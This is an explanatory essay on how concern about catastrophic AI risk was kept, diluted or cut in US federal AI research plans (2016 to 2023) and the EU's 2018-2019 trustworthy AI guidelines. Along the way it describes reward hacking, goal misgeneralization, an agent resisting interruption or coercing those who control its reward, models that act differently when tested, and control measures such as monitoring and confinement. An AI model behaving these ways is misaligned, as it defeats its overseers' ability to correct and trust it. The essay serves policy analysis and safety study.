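# How catastrophic risk faded from trustworthy and responsible AI policy

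## From AI catastrophe to engineering reliability: the terms and the question

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction. Around 2016, as governments began to write AI strategies, some people worried about this risk presented it to officials as an engineering problem. They argued that AI systems, like bridges and aircraft, sometimes fail in ways their designers did not intend, and that testing and better design can make them robust and reliable. Governments adopted this vocabulary, added bias, privacy and transparency, and published the result under the names "trustworthy AI" and "responsible AI". They often left out catastrophic risk or gave it a single sentence.

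Trustworthy AI is a policy term for AI with certain qualities, usually including safety, robustness, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. Responsible AI, a term used by companies as much as by governments, means developing and using AI under similar principles, with an emphasis on how organisations behave. Neither term specifies how serious a harm must be. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice is unsafe, and so is an AI system that escapes human control, so a policy on trustworthy AI may discuss loss of control at length, briefly or not at all.

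### Why proponents spoke of accidents

The worry about loss of control is roughly that an AI system that plans its own actions will pursue whatever objective it acquired in training, which may differ from what its makers wanted. Because resources and continued operation help with almost any objective, a capable enough system would have reason to gather resources and keep itself running, even against people trying to correct it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized this argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

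For many researchers, "AI safety" means preventing this danger. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, call this the catastrophic conception of the field. They contrast it with an engineering conception, which treats AI safety as part of the older discipline of finding hazards in built systems, estimating their likelihood and managing them. In 2016, governments could adopt the engineering conception much more easily.

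That summer the White House held four public events on AI and asked for written comments. In *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, Conn (2016) recalled watching all four events and hearing researchers insist that talks keep to short-term issues, then describe their own work in terms of control, transparency and bias. The written comments show a similar split. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of very advanced AI, collected some of them in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wanted doomsday scenarios kept out of serious policy discussion. Stephen Smith, writing for AAAI, a scientific society for AI, reported that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence. But Smith also called research on safer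 and more robust AI urgent and asked for a funded discipline of "AI Safety Engineering", arguing that losing control of an AI system is no different from losing control of any other autonomous system.

Bostrom's own submission suited such readers. It offered four "shovel ready" research topics for long-term concerns, which a machine-learning laboratory could start on immediately. They included how to halt a system that has an incentive to resist interruption, and how to stop a learning algorithm from taking its objective too literally. Another proponent, Andrew Critch of MIRI, instead discussed human-level AI openly and asked for a "security mindset", the habit of searching for ways a clever machine might get around its constraints. This is how people prepare for an opponent, so it fits badly with describing AI failures as accidents.

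### The five concrete problems

The standard text for accident framing, which presents AI danger as the unintended failure of an engineered system, appeared in June 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result from poor design of working AI systems. It deliberately set aside superintelligence scenarios because they could lead to imprecise speculation and were unnecessary for a productive discussion of accidents. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), the announcement on Google's research blog, described the aim as AI systems that "operate safely and reliably".

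In Conn's interview, Dario Amodei explained that the same problems, in a system more powerful than humans, lead to the scenarios Bostrom describes, so it would be too simple to call the paper's wording a disguise. He called his disagreement with people focused on those scenarios "more tactical" because he wanted problems that researchers could test on existing systems, correct and test again. The wording was still persuasive. Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries, praised the paper, and headlines credited Google with getting practical. Amodei thought vagueness was much of what had put off sceptics like Etzioni.

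The paper's running example is a robot that cleans an office. Two of the five problems come from giving it the wrong objective. If the robot is rewarded only for moving a box across the room, it may knock over a vase in its path, which is a *negative side effect*. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes, which is *reward hacking*. *Scalable oversight* concerns an objective that is right but takes too much time or effort to check often. The robot should throw out candy wrappers and keep phones, but it can't practically ask a person about every object. The other two problems come from how the robot learns. *Safe exploration* means trying new actions while avoiding disastrous ones, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. *Robustness to distributional shift* means coping with conditions that differ from training, as when a robot that learned to use harsh chemicals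 on factory floors starts work in an office.

People soon read the list in two ways, both fair. Alex Kozak of X, formerly Google X, told the White House that these were the right challenges for "better and safer real-world products". Five years later, the practical guide *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) listed the same five as the problems of a field focused on long-term risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.

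| Problem | Without catastrophe in mind | With catastrophe in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | A robot breaks a vase | A system with control of vital infrastructure wrecks things people need because its objective left them out |
| Reward hacking | An advertising system exploits a feedback loop and loses revenue until engineers replace it | An agent coerces or harms the people who control its reward |
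| Scalable oversight | A robot learns what to throw away from a few answers | People supervise a system whose work they can no longer judge |
| Safe exploration | A robot helicopter crashes while learning to fly | An agent in charge of essential services tries something that nobody can reverse |
| Distributional shift | A speech recogniser fails on unfamiliar accents | An agent keeps its skills in a new setting and uses them for the wrong goal |

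Amodei and colleagues mostly left readers to fill in the right-hand column. They mentioned superintelligence in the introduction to set it aside, returned to it briefly in a survey of related efforts, and wrote in closing that the risk of larger accidents is "more difficult to gauge". Catastrophic risk was therefore already marginal in their paper before any government reworked its ideas.

### One phrase, two dangers

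Distributional shift shows how much the two readings can differ. A bank might use a model to predict which loan applicants will default. The model learns from past loans, in which applications *x* and outcomes *y* follow one distribution, *p*₀, but new applicants follow another, *p*\*. Suppose 80% of past borrowers were salaried and 20% self-employed, and the model is wrong about 5% of salaried and 15% of self-employed borrowers. Its error rate on past loans is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%. If the bank moves into a market where half the applicants are self-employed, its error rate rises to 10%.

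The bank can predict this if the link between application and outcome stays the same, that is, if *p*₀(*y*|*x*) = *p*\*(*y*|*x*). It weights each past case by *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), which is 0.625 for salaried and 2.5 for self-employed borrowers, and calculates the 10% figure before lending any money. In a recession the link itself changes, because people with good applications lose their jobs, and the weighted estimate is no longer reliable. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that the assumption of a stable link is untestable, so a model that relies on it may fail silently. They wanted a system to perform well in most new conditions and to detect when it is performing badly, so that it can refer the decision to a person. A bank can test for both on loans from other years and regions. The remaining errors harm applicants, but the bank can find many of them in repayment records and withdraw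 the model.

An agent is a system that chooses a series of actions in pursuit of a goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that stay competent in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) recounts one of the experiments. The agent earned reward for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. In training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent skilfully went on collecting keys, even though most were now useless.

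The reward was correct, since it had always been for opening boxes. The agent also kept its abilities, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) makes that part of the definition. The system could still do what its designers intended, but it behaves consistently with some other goal. An agent that competently pursues a wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas one that is merely confused in a new setting tends to achieve little.

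A good result on the bank's kind of test is weak evidence that this danger is absent. In every trial with more boxes than keys, the goals "open boxes" and "collect keys" lead to nearly the same actions, so a success rate of 99.9% fits either goal. More trials of the same sort do not help, and the tester has to guess which change of conditions would make the two goals lead to different actions. Ordinary improvements can even increase the danger. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an agent with one component that predicts the results of its actions and another that scores them. Better prediction makes the agent more reliable in the everyday sense, but if the scoring is biased, it also makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. Some recent models can also distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International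 AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release for an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

The contrast is less clear in practice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cautions that nobody can yet show conclusively that such agents have learned a wrong goal, and that in realistic settings a wrong goal often shows up as incompetence. A loan model can also learn to rely on the wrong feature, such as a postcode that happened to track income in the training data. A firmer difference is that the loan model issues a score, which a person can overrule, while an agent goes on to act.

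### What accident framing leaves out

By 2019 analysts commonly divided AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which people use it unethically or maliciously. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both categories cover only the last step before the harm, so policymakers who rely on them focus on making engineers more careful or users better behaved. They added a third category, structural risk, which arises when technology changes the incentives and pressures under which everyone acts. European railways before 1914 worked as designed and nobody misused them, but on one interpretation their rigid timetables forced quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise and helped cause the First World War. AI could similarly undermine nuclear deterrence if it helped one state find another's hidden missiles. The threatened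 state might then strike early in a crisis, causing a catastrophe even though no system had malfunctioned.

An apparent accident can also have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would look bad beside competitors' cars. The engineers were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Testing the vision system's robustness would not have revealed the cause.

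Defenders of the word "accident" can reasonably reply that it need not excuse anyone. In a discussion under the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the researcher Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. But the word directs attention to a product and its maker, and a race between companies or states has no single maker.

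Accident framing also has trouble with a system that works against its developers. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) divide unintended behaviour into mistakes and misalignment. In a mistake, the AI does not know that its outputs will cause harm, as when an agent overloads a power line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, in a deliberately broad sense of "knowingly". They leave mistakes out of the plan because they expect standard safety engineering to work well on them and consider severe harm from them much less likely than from misalignment or misuse. Against misalignment they propose, among other things, treating the system as an untrusted insider, with monitoring and limits on its access. *Concrete Problems*,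 the founding text of accident framing, also used a power grid in one of its most alarming examples, in which an agent wrongly but confidently concludes that a region needs more power. By DeepMind's later division that is a mistake, the kind of failure the plan leaves out.

### Dilution, and four questions to detect it

Dilution occurs when an agenda keeps the language of a concern but the concern's catastrophic content disappears, shrinks or has no effect. The definition does not include motive, so an official may dilute a concern in good faith or because the evidence for it looks weak. Safety-washing is the separate charge that organisations gain credit for safety through work that does little about the danger, and it needs its own evidence.

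Vocabulary alone cannot show that a policy has diluted concern about catastrophic risk. Engineers spoke of robust and reliable systems long before anyone applied those words to superintelligence, so a policy that uses them may not have its origins in fears of catastrophe. Documents that use these words can also address catastrophic risk in full. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts reliability problems and possible loss of control in one category, malfunctions, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has "Trustworthy, Reliable and Secure AI Ecosystem" in its subtitle and includes a separate section on assessing loss-of-control risk.

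Four questions, put to each document or institution, give a better test than its vocabulary:

1. **Do the authors name catastrophic risk?** "Unintended harm" is not enough. Extinction, mass death or lasting loss of human control is.
2. **Does it stand in the main text or in the margin?** Footnotes, preambles, annexes and lists of topics for later work are the margin.
3. **Does any requirement depend on it?** One way to find out is to strike the catastrophic passages and see whether anybody's duties change.
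4. **Did money, staff or authority follow?** The answer lies in budgets, appointments and statutes, and it can differ from the other three. A government may found a testing office for ordinary reliability, never mention catastrophe, and still end up with people and equipment that it can later turn to the larger danger, which is why some defend broad agendas as a way to build capacity.

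## White House AI plans from 2016 to 2023

In October 2016 the White House published two documents in response to that summer's workshops and written comments. The first was a general report with 23 recommendations, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch. The second was a plan for federal AI research, which the council revised in 2019 under President Trump and in 2023 under President Biden. Each revision started from the earlier text, so comparing the versions shows what officials kept, added and cut.

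### The "same policies" argument

The council openly discussed catastrophic risk. It described an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever more intelligent successors and machines soon far surpass people. If such machines controlled many critical systems, people could end up "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The council said that this was a familiar science fiction story and that many researchers expected AI to become a helper or teammate instead. It concluded that concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

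Timing was part of the reason. The council thought general AI was at least decades away, and the officials who signed its covering letter called human-level machines very unlikely within 20 years. But its main argument does not require catastrophe to be improbable. It goes roughly like this:

1. The fears about superintelligence are either correct or mistaken, and officials cannot yet tell which.
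2. In both cases the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term.
3. Those policies are to tackle the security, privacy and safety problems that already exist, which is the best way to build capacity for larger ones, and to invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.
4. Officials can therefore choose today's policies without deciding whether the fears are correct.

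A little notation shows why this is attractive. Let *p* be the probability that the fears are correct. The expected value of a policy *a* is

*p* × V(*a*, if correct) + (1 − *p*) × V(*a*, if mistaken).

If one policy has the highest value in both cases, it is the best choice for every *p*, so people who disagree about *p* can still agree on what to do.

The word "almost" matters because a policy can be almost right and still omit the most important item. Suppose the best policies for the two cases differ only in a research programme on controlling very advanced AI. The programme costs $50 million and prevents $500 billion of damage if the fears are correct, but it is useless if they are mistaken. It is worth funding whenever *p*, the probability that the fears are correct, is above 1 in 10,000 ($50 million divided by $500 billion). These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies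 to any very large loss, so officials still have to think about *p*.

The argument also depends on the assumption that work on present problems prepares a government for later ones. Some of it does, since an agency that hires people to test medical AI will have staff who know how to test other systems. But the experiment with boxes and keys showed that an agent can pass ordinary tests while pursuing the wrong goal, and better privacy protection would not reveal that problem.

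Waiting is safe only if officials will notice the danger in time to act. The council asked researchers how a government could recognise that general AI was approaching, and recommended that a subcommittee track the milestones and report on them to senior officials. In a *Wired* interview quoted by MIRI, President Obama also thought it prudent to look for benchmarks of general intelligence, and expected that a later generation would "see it coming and figure it out". Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI had argued for an earlier start, writing in a comment to the White House that public funding could help researchers work on aligning AI with its users' values before serious problems occurred.

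The milestones turned out to be closer than the council's timetable suggested. One milestone was a system that could learn to translate English into Spanish and then apply that knowledge to translating Chinese into French or writing poetry in Russian. Large language models could do all of this by 2023, seven years into the 20-year period in which officials had thought human-level AI very unlikely. The council had also warned that competition might make companies more secretive, which would make progress harder to monitor.

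The second half of step 3, investing in longer-term research, is therefore important because it accounts for most of the difference between the two cases. Without that investment, the government is left with the policy that suits a world in which the fears are mistaken.

### How readers took it, and what the council did with the five problems

MIRI called the report "very promising" and drew attention to its recommendation on longer-term research. MIRI's enthusiasm is easier to understand given some of the advice the White House had received. The US Chamber of Commerce, for example, had written that fears of rogue AI rest on a basic misunderstanding of the technology. The AI researcher Alan Bundy, of the University of Edinburgh, approved of the report for nearly the opposite reason. Bundy (2017), in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, wrote that it "wisely ignores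 concerns about the Singularity", the point at which machines overtake people. The council had in fact acknowledged those concerns, which is what MIRI welcomed, but Bundy was judging the passage by how little it changed.

The low priority probably reflected what officials believed. Ed Felten, who co-chaired the subcommittee that developed the report, was sceptical of the singularity. His *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* argued that the supposed event could hardly be a singularity in the mathematical sense.

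Accident framing influenced the report more than superintelligence did. Dario Amodei spoke at the White House workshop on safety, and the council reprinted the cleaning-robot version of all five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It then summed them up as the question of how to "give intelligent machines common sense". That summary fits the robot that puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet much better than it fits reward hacking. A robot that shuts its eyes so that it sees no mess has found an effective way to earn its reward, and a more intelligent robot would find better ones. By treating the five problems as a lack of intelligence, the council lost the paper's point that some of them get worse as systems become more capable, which is what connects them to catastrophe.

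It also linked safety to fairness, arguing that at a technical level both are about avoiding unintended behaviour and producing evidence that failures are unlikely. That is a reasonable view, and it let officials treat a biased sentencing tool and an unsafe robot as related problems. But while federal agencies were to make sure that the AI they use for important decisions about individuals is effective and fair, the recommendation on safety engineering was addressed to AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies, and gave no agency anything to do.

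### Strategy 4 in three research plans

The companion document was the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. Strategy 4 of the plan's seven strategies dealt with safety and security. The plan listed four sources of difficulty. Three were that AI systems work in settings too complex to test completely, that some keep learning after release, and that their users affect how they perform. The other was "goal misspecification", meaning that the goals people program into a system may differ from the goals they intended.

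Goal misspecification is central to the worry about loss of control, but officials credited their list to a 2015 presentation on the Defense Department's plans for autonomous systems. Engineers had identified the same problem separately. The officials cited the literature on catastrophe in a footnote to a sentence on the need for more investment in AI safety and security. The footnote lists *Concrete Problems* and three other works, including a survey called "Responses to catastrophic AGI risk", whose title contains the only use of the word "catastrophic" in Strategy 4.

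The most striking passage comes at the end, just before Strategy 5, under the heading "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment". It is two sentences long. Officials wrote that AI systems may eventually be capable of "recursive self-improvement", making substantial changes to their own software without human programmers, and they asked for four kinds of research:

- self-monitoring architectures, which check that a system still behaves as its designers originally intended
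- confinement strategies, which prevent a system's release while people are evaluating it
- value learning, in which a system infers what its users want
- value frameworks that provably resist a system's changes to itself

Confinement and the plan's other remedies are meant for a system that might escape human direction, not for a model that scores loan applications. Researchers who worried about superintelligence had developed several of them. Officials never explained what would happen if the remedies failed. They also encouraged research towards general-purpose AI under Strategy 1, so the plan supported work on both building general AI and keeping it safe.

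In *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), the National Science and Technology Council added an introduction titled "Creating robust and trustworthy AI systems" above the old text of Strategy 4. It was mainly about people attacking AI systems. Researchers had learned how to make AI "do the wrong thing, learn the wrong thing, or reveal the wrong thing", using inputs designed to fool a model, corrupted training data, and techniques that recover private information from a finished model. The 2016 passage on self-improvement, by contrast, was about a system that might itself become the problem.

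The new introduction was mostly about attackers, but the council also wanted methods for the "containment" of AI that would keep pace with its capability, and ways to measure the safety of "increasingly powerful systems". Below the introduction, it reprinted the 2016 text, including the discussion of goal misspecification, the long-term passage and the footnote on catastrophic risk. Nearly 50 people and organisations had commented on the old plan. Many wanted more on trustworthy AI, which they took to include fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. None asked the government to drop a strategy, and the passage on self-improving AI seems to have survived because nobody objected to it.

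The council rewrote Strategy 4 in its *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update*. It defined safety as "mitigating against a system producing new harm", which it described as consistent with the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. The definition sets no minimum or maximum for the harm, so it covers both a wrongly refused loan and human extinction. Most of the research listed under the strategy would apply to either: testing methods that work on larger models, mathematical proofs that software stays within limits, and checks on systems made of many interacting parts.

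In one paragraph, however, the council listed long-term dangers still to be dealt with, including an "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence, which might arise from AI that modifies itself or in some other way. It also listed the risk that society might come to depend on AI so deeply that it suffers large and unpredictable harm, and the risk of specification gaming, in which a system meets a numerical target without doing the task. The council concluded that all these risks are hard to quantify and need more research.

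In the 2023 plan, officials named the danger they had left unnamed in 2016, but they cut the remedies that the earlier plan described. Self-monitoring, confinement and the rest of the four-part list are missing from the new Strategy 4, although a sentence on security mentions the need for ways to measure "goal alignment". The plan also treats specification gaming as a distant risk, but the term covers much of what Amodei and colleagues called reward hacking, which researchers could already study in existing systems.

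### What the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute asked for

The White House invited comments before revising the plan in 2023. In its *RFI Response* (2022), the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilisation, supported all eight strategies of the 2019 plan and suggested changes to seven. For Strategy 4, it recommended creating a "dynamic" programme of safety research that would keep up with the technology. It expected harm to become more frequent as more people used AI, and more severe as they used it where more was at stake. It wrote that some safety methods might keep working on advanced systems, while others would need adapting. If so, a government cannot prepare for future systems by relying on current safety work, which is largely what the council had proposed in 2016.

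The institute said "catastrophic harm" might become more likely as AI was used in crucial sectors such as agriculture and as general-purpose systems spread across many sectors at once. Apart from the institute's name, the word "catastrophic" appeared nowhere else in the eight pages. The institute did not mention superintelligence or extinction, and it pointed out that safer AI would bring economic benefits because people could use it in more sensitive settings. Like Amodei and colleagues six years earlier, the institute addressed officials largely in terms they already accepted, even though its main subject was catastrophe.

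The council adopted at most some of this. The 2023 update calls for safety methods that can handle larger models, but the 2019 update had already called for methods that scale with AI's capability. The 2023 update's warning about dependence on AI throughout daily life is the closest match to the institute's comments. The update did not set up the forward-looking programme or any procedure for changing safety research as systems became more capable.

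However, the council used the term "existential risk", which the institute had avoided. By the time the update appeared in May 2023, ChatGPT had been public for six months and many more people were debating extreme risks from AI, so the choice of term probably had little to do with a comment submitted in March 2022. The updated plan described the danger in stronger terms than the institute had, but it included less preparation than the institute wanted.

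### Money and the four questions

Federal agencies spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, according to the 2016 report, and an estimated $1.2 billion in 2016. The research plans only loosely influenced this spending. Michael Kratsios, who introduced the 2019 update for the White House, wrote that it set expectations for the overall portfolio but did not define research agendas for particular agencies. An agency could therefore follow the plan without funding any research on confinement or value learning.

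The 2019 update lists what agencies had begun under Strategy 4 since 2016. The intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, had announced two programmes, SAILS and TrojAI, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had announced a third, GARD, all meant to protect AI systems from attack. The Department of Transportation had issued guidance on automated vehicles, and the Defense Department had promised to lead in "military ethics and AI safety". None of these efforts was meant to address the concerns in the long-term passage. TrojAI may still help with them, because a method for finding behaviour that an attacker hid in a model might also find behaviour the model picked up by itself in training. The clearest case of funding specifically for AI safety is a National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems, which began in 2023.

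The four questions give different answers for the four documents:

| | 2016 report | 2016 research plan | 2019 update | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is catastrophic risk named? | Yes, including extinction | Only in the title of a cited survey | Only in the title of a cited survey | Yes, as "existential risk" |
| Main text or margin? | Main text, where the council sets it aside | Remedies in a short closing passage, the risk in a footnote | The same passage and footnote, below a new introduction | One paragraph, absent from the executive summary |
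| Does a requirement depend on it? | In part: tracking milestones towards general AI | No binding duty, but four lines of research | No binding duty, but the same four lines | No, only a call for more research |
| Did money, staff or authority follow? | No dedicated budget | Programmes against attacks on AI | No long-term programme among those listed | A science foundation programme from the same year |

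The council's monitoring of milestones is only partial evidence of concern about superintelligence, because the council also wanted early warning of AI advances in other countries. That reason alone would have justified much of the monitoring.

Catastrophic risk stayed in White House AI plans from 2016 to 2023 rather than gradually disappearing. The Obama White House made the bluntest statement about extinction in 2016, though it wanted the concern to have little influence. The Trump administration kept the long-term research agenda intact. The Biden administration's 2023 update moved the risk from a footnote into the main text and mentioned it more plainly than either earlier plan, but diluted the topic by giving less detail about what researchers should do. The 2016 report is harder to classify because it gave a reason for setting the concern aside and proposed monitoring that could have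 shown that judgment to be wrong.

### The next research plan

In April 2025 the second Trump administration began work on replacing the 2023 update. NITRD's *Request for Information* (2025) invited the public to suggest how to rewrite the plan so that the United States would be the "unrivaled world leader" in AI. The stated aims were faster innovation, economic and national security, human flourishing and continued American dominance, with no separate aim for safety. ITIF, a think tank that favours rapid innovation, observed in its *Comments to OSTP and NITRD* (2025) that the plan "has always reflected the priorities of the administration". It wanted the new version to make "unlocking AI" its guiding goal.

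The White House promised the new plan that July in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). It also wanted the plan to give priority to interpretability (understanding how a model arrives at its outputs), control and robustness, because people cannot easily use unpredictable models in defence or other work where lives are at stake. Such research could also help with loss of control, so the administration had kept part of the safety agenda but justified it only by reliability. Two months later, AI and quantum computing headed the administration's research priorities for fiscal year 2027, Axios reported in *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). In its memo to agencies, the administration warned that "American dominance is not guaranteed".

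More money for AI did follow, but for a different purpose. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported a large commitment to using AI in science, while the White House expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027. The replacement plan had apparently not appeared by late summer 2026. On 20 August, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) noted that the White House science office still owed an AI plan. A week later, the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found progress on most of the Action Plan's 103 recommendations.

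## The European Union's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, 2018 to 2019

The European Union's first major document on AI ethics, the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, was a guide for companies and public bodies that build or use AI, whereas the White House research plans were mainly for federal agencies. A draft was published in December 2018 and the final version in April 2019. Arguments about artificial general intelligence continued until the last hour of the drafters' last meeting. The draft has a subsection on long-term dangers, with footnotes explaining each one. The final version has only a short paragraph on the subject and mentions the dangers only in a footnote, which adds that many people think them unrealistic.

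### The expert group

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) in June 2018. It asked the group to write ethics guidelines and separate policy and investment recommendations for governments. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) is an account by the group's coordinator at the Commission. Many organisations had already published lists of ethical principles, and the Commission wanted a single European framework that developers could put into practice. The guidelines were meant to be voluntary from the start.

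The Commission chose 52 members from 28 countries. In slides for the European Parliament, one of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger of the University of Mainz, counted 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and complained that only four were philosophers. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta included trade associations and counted 26 members from industry, half the group. Members came from Airbus, Google, IBM, Nokia and SAP, and from the consumer organisation BEUC and the European trade union confederation. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute, was also a member, so at least one prominent advocate of work on catastrophic risk took part.

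The group's rules gave members in the minority a good deal of power. Members were to adopt documents by consensus and vote only if that failed, and anyone who disagreed could withhold their signature and publish a dissent. They also had little time, because the Commission wanted a draft within six months and a final text three months later. The group met in person only nine times.

### The December draft

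AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) says that trustworthy AI should have an "ethical purpose", meaning that it respects rights, law and basic values. It should also be "technically robust and reliable", because even people with good intentions can cause unintentional harm if they lack technical mastery. This second requirement frames harm as an accident, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* does, but the group did not cite that paper and may have taken the idea from ordinary engineering.

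The draft's first chapter, on rights and principles, ends with five "critical concerns". Four cover things people could already do or were trying to do: identify individuals without their consent, pass off AI systems as human, score citizens on their general conduct, and build lethal autonomous weapons. The fifth, section 5.5, is headed "Potential longer-term concerns". The group printed a notice above it saying that the subsection had been "highly controversial" and that members had not agreed on how concerning its contents were.

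The argument of section 5.5 is short. All current AI works in narrow domains and needs people to specify its targets. Over a longer period, however, one can identify dangers that are speculative and perhaps very improbable but could do very great harm. A sensible approach to risk therefore keeps them in view and invests resources in reducing uncertainty about them. The group gave three examples and explained each in a footnote:

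- **Artificial consciousness.** If machines could have experiences, people might create a large amount of suffering in them, and some machines might need rights. The group noted that laboratories in France, the United States and Japan already had this aim.
- **Artificial moral agents.** These are systems that reach moral judgments by themselves and act on them. They could make it hard to hold people responsible and could threaten human self-determination.
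- **Self-improving general AI.** A system that develops a more powerful successor, without supervision, might "lose alignment with human values, even if its designers carefully implemented them".

Only self-improving AI could lead to the kind of catastrophic risk Bostrom described. The agent that collected useless keys had learned the wrong goal in training. With self-improving AI, the designers give the first system the right goal, but the goal changes as each system builds the next. Small errors could accumulate. If each generation independently had a 99% chance of preserving its predecessor's values, the original values would survive 100 generations only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). The 99% is illustrative, as the group gave no estimate. The draft does not mention extinction or mass death, only harm that could be "very high".

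Grouping the three examples probably made the passage harder to defend. A member who thought conscious machines were far-fetched could dismiss the whole list, although self-improving AI need not be conscious to be dangerous. Metzinger was particularly interested in artificial consciousness, and in his slides for the European Parliament he listed it separately from general AI among the issues the guidelines had failed to settle.

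### What changed by April

The group invited comments on the draft for six weeks and received more than 500. Smuha calls general AI and artificial moral agents the "most blatant example" of a subject on which the public was as divided as the experts. Some commenters found the draft too negative about AI, while others found it too optimistic.

The expert group wrote the final text, which appeared on 8 April 2019 as the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The Commission supported the guidelines the same day in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The group had split "ethical purpose" into two requirements, so trustworthy AI now had to be lawful, ethical and robust. It had also moved the critical concerns from the first chapter to a closing section that begins with examples of AI's benefits. The table compares the two versions of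 the long-term passage.

| | December 2018 draft | April 2019 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Chapter on rights and principles, before the requirements | Closing section, after the assessment list |
| Examples | Three, named in the main text | A longer list that includes superintelligence, but only in footnote 76 |
| Why they are dangerous | A footnote on each | No explanation |
| Likelihood and harm | Probability perhaps very low, harm perhaps very high | High impact, uncertain development |
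| Action | Keep them in view and "invest resources" in reducing uncertainty | Keep them in view and make "regular assessments" |
| Disagreement | A notice that members did not agree | A remark that many others think the examples unrealistic |

The most serious loss is the draft's explanation of how a system might lose alignment, which showed why careful design might not be enough. In its place, the final version only names some controversial ideas. The December notice favored neither side of the disagreement over these ideas, but footnote 76 in the final version contrasts "some" who take the examples seriously with "many others" who do not.

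The call for resources disappeared too. In a footnote to the draft, the group wrote that nobody can scientifically calculate the probability of a "black swan", an event so rare that it may never have happened before. When a probability is that uncertain, learning more about it can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a precaution costs €1 billion and would prevent a loss of €10 trillion, and officials think the probability of the loss is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Without further research they should pay for the precaution, because the expected loss is about €5 billion. If research could establish which probability is right, half the time they could skip the precaution and accept an expected loss of only €10 million, so the research would be worth up to €495 million. These amounts are made up, but they show why the draft's request was reasonable even for someone who thought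 the danger very improbable. Regular assessments could also reduce the uncertainty, but they would need funding and someone responsible for making them, and the group provided for neither.

The group shortened the long-term section and removed most of its content, but did not delete it. Klöver and Fanta went too far when they reported that the section had "disappeared completely" and survived only as a hint in a footnote, since the paragraph with the request for regular assessments is in the main text. Metzinger also overstated the point when he wrote that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks".

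### How the long-term passage shrank

On 18 and 19 March 2019, the group held its final meeting before adopting the guidelines. According to Smuha, most members accepted that long-term risks deserve assessment, but the group disagreed over whether general AI and artificial moral agents count as such risks. The published text has the agreed point in the paragraph and the disputed examples in the footnote.

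Klöver and Fanta, who had interviewed Metzinger and other members, give a more dramatic account. They report that Virginia Dignum of Umeå University and Luciano Floridi of Oxford, both academics who work on AI ethics, threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in the document. They quote neither of them, and the only reason they give is that the passage went too far for some members. Floridi had already argued, in a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, that truly intelligent machines are logically possible but wholly implausible. Someone who believes that could reasonably object to a practical guide that discusses such machines alongside facial recognition, but Dignum's reasons are less clear.

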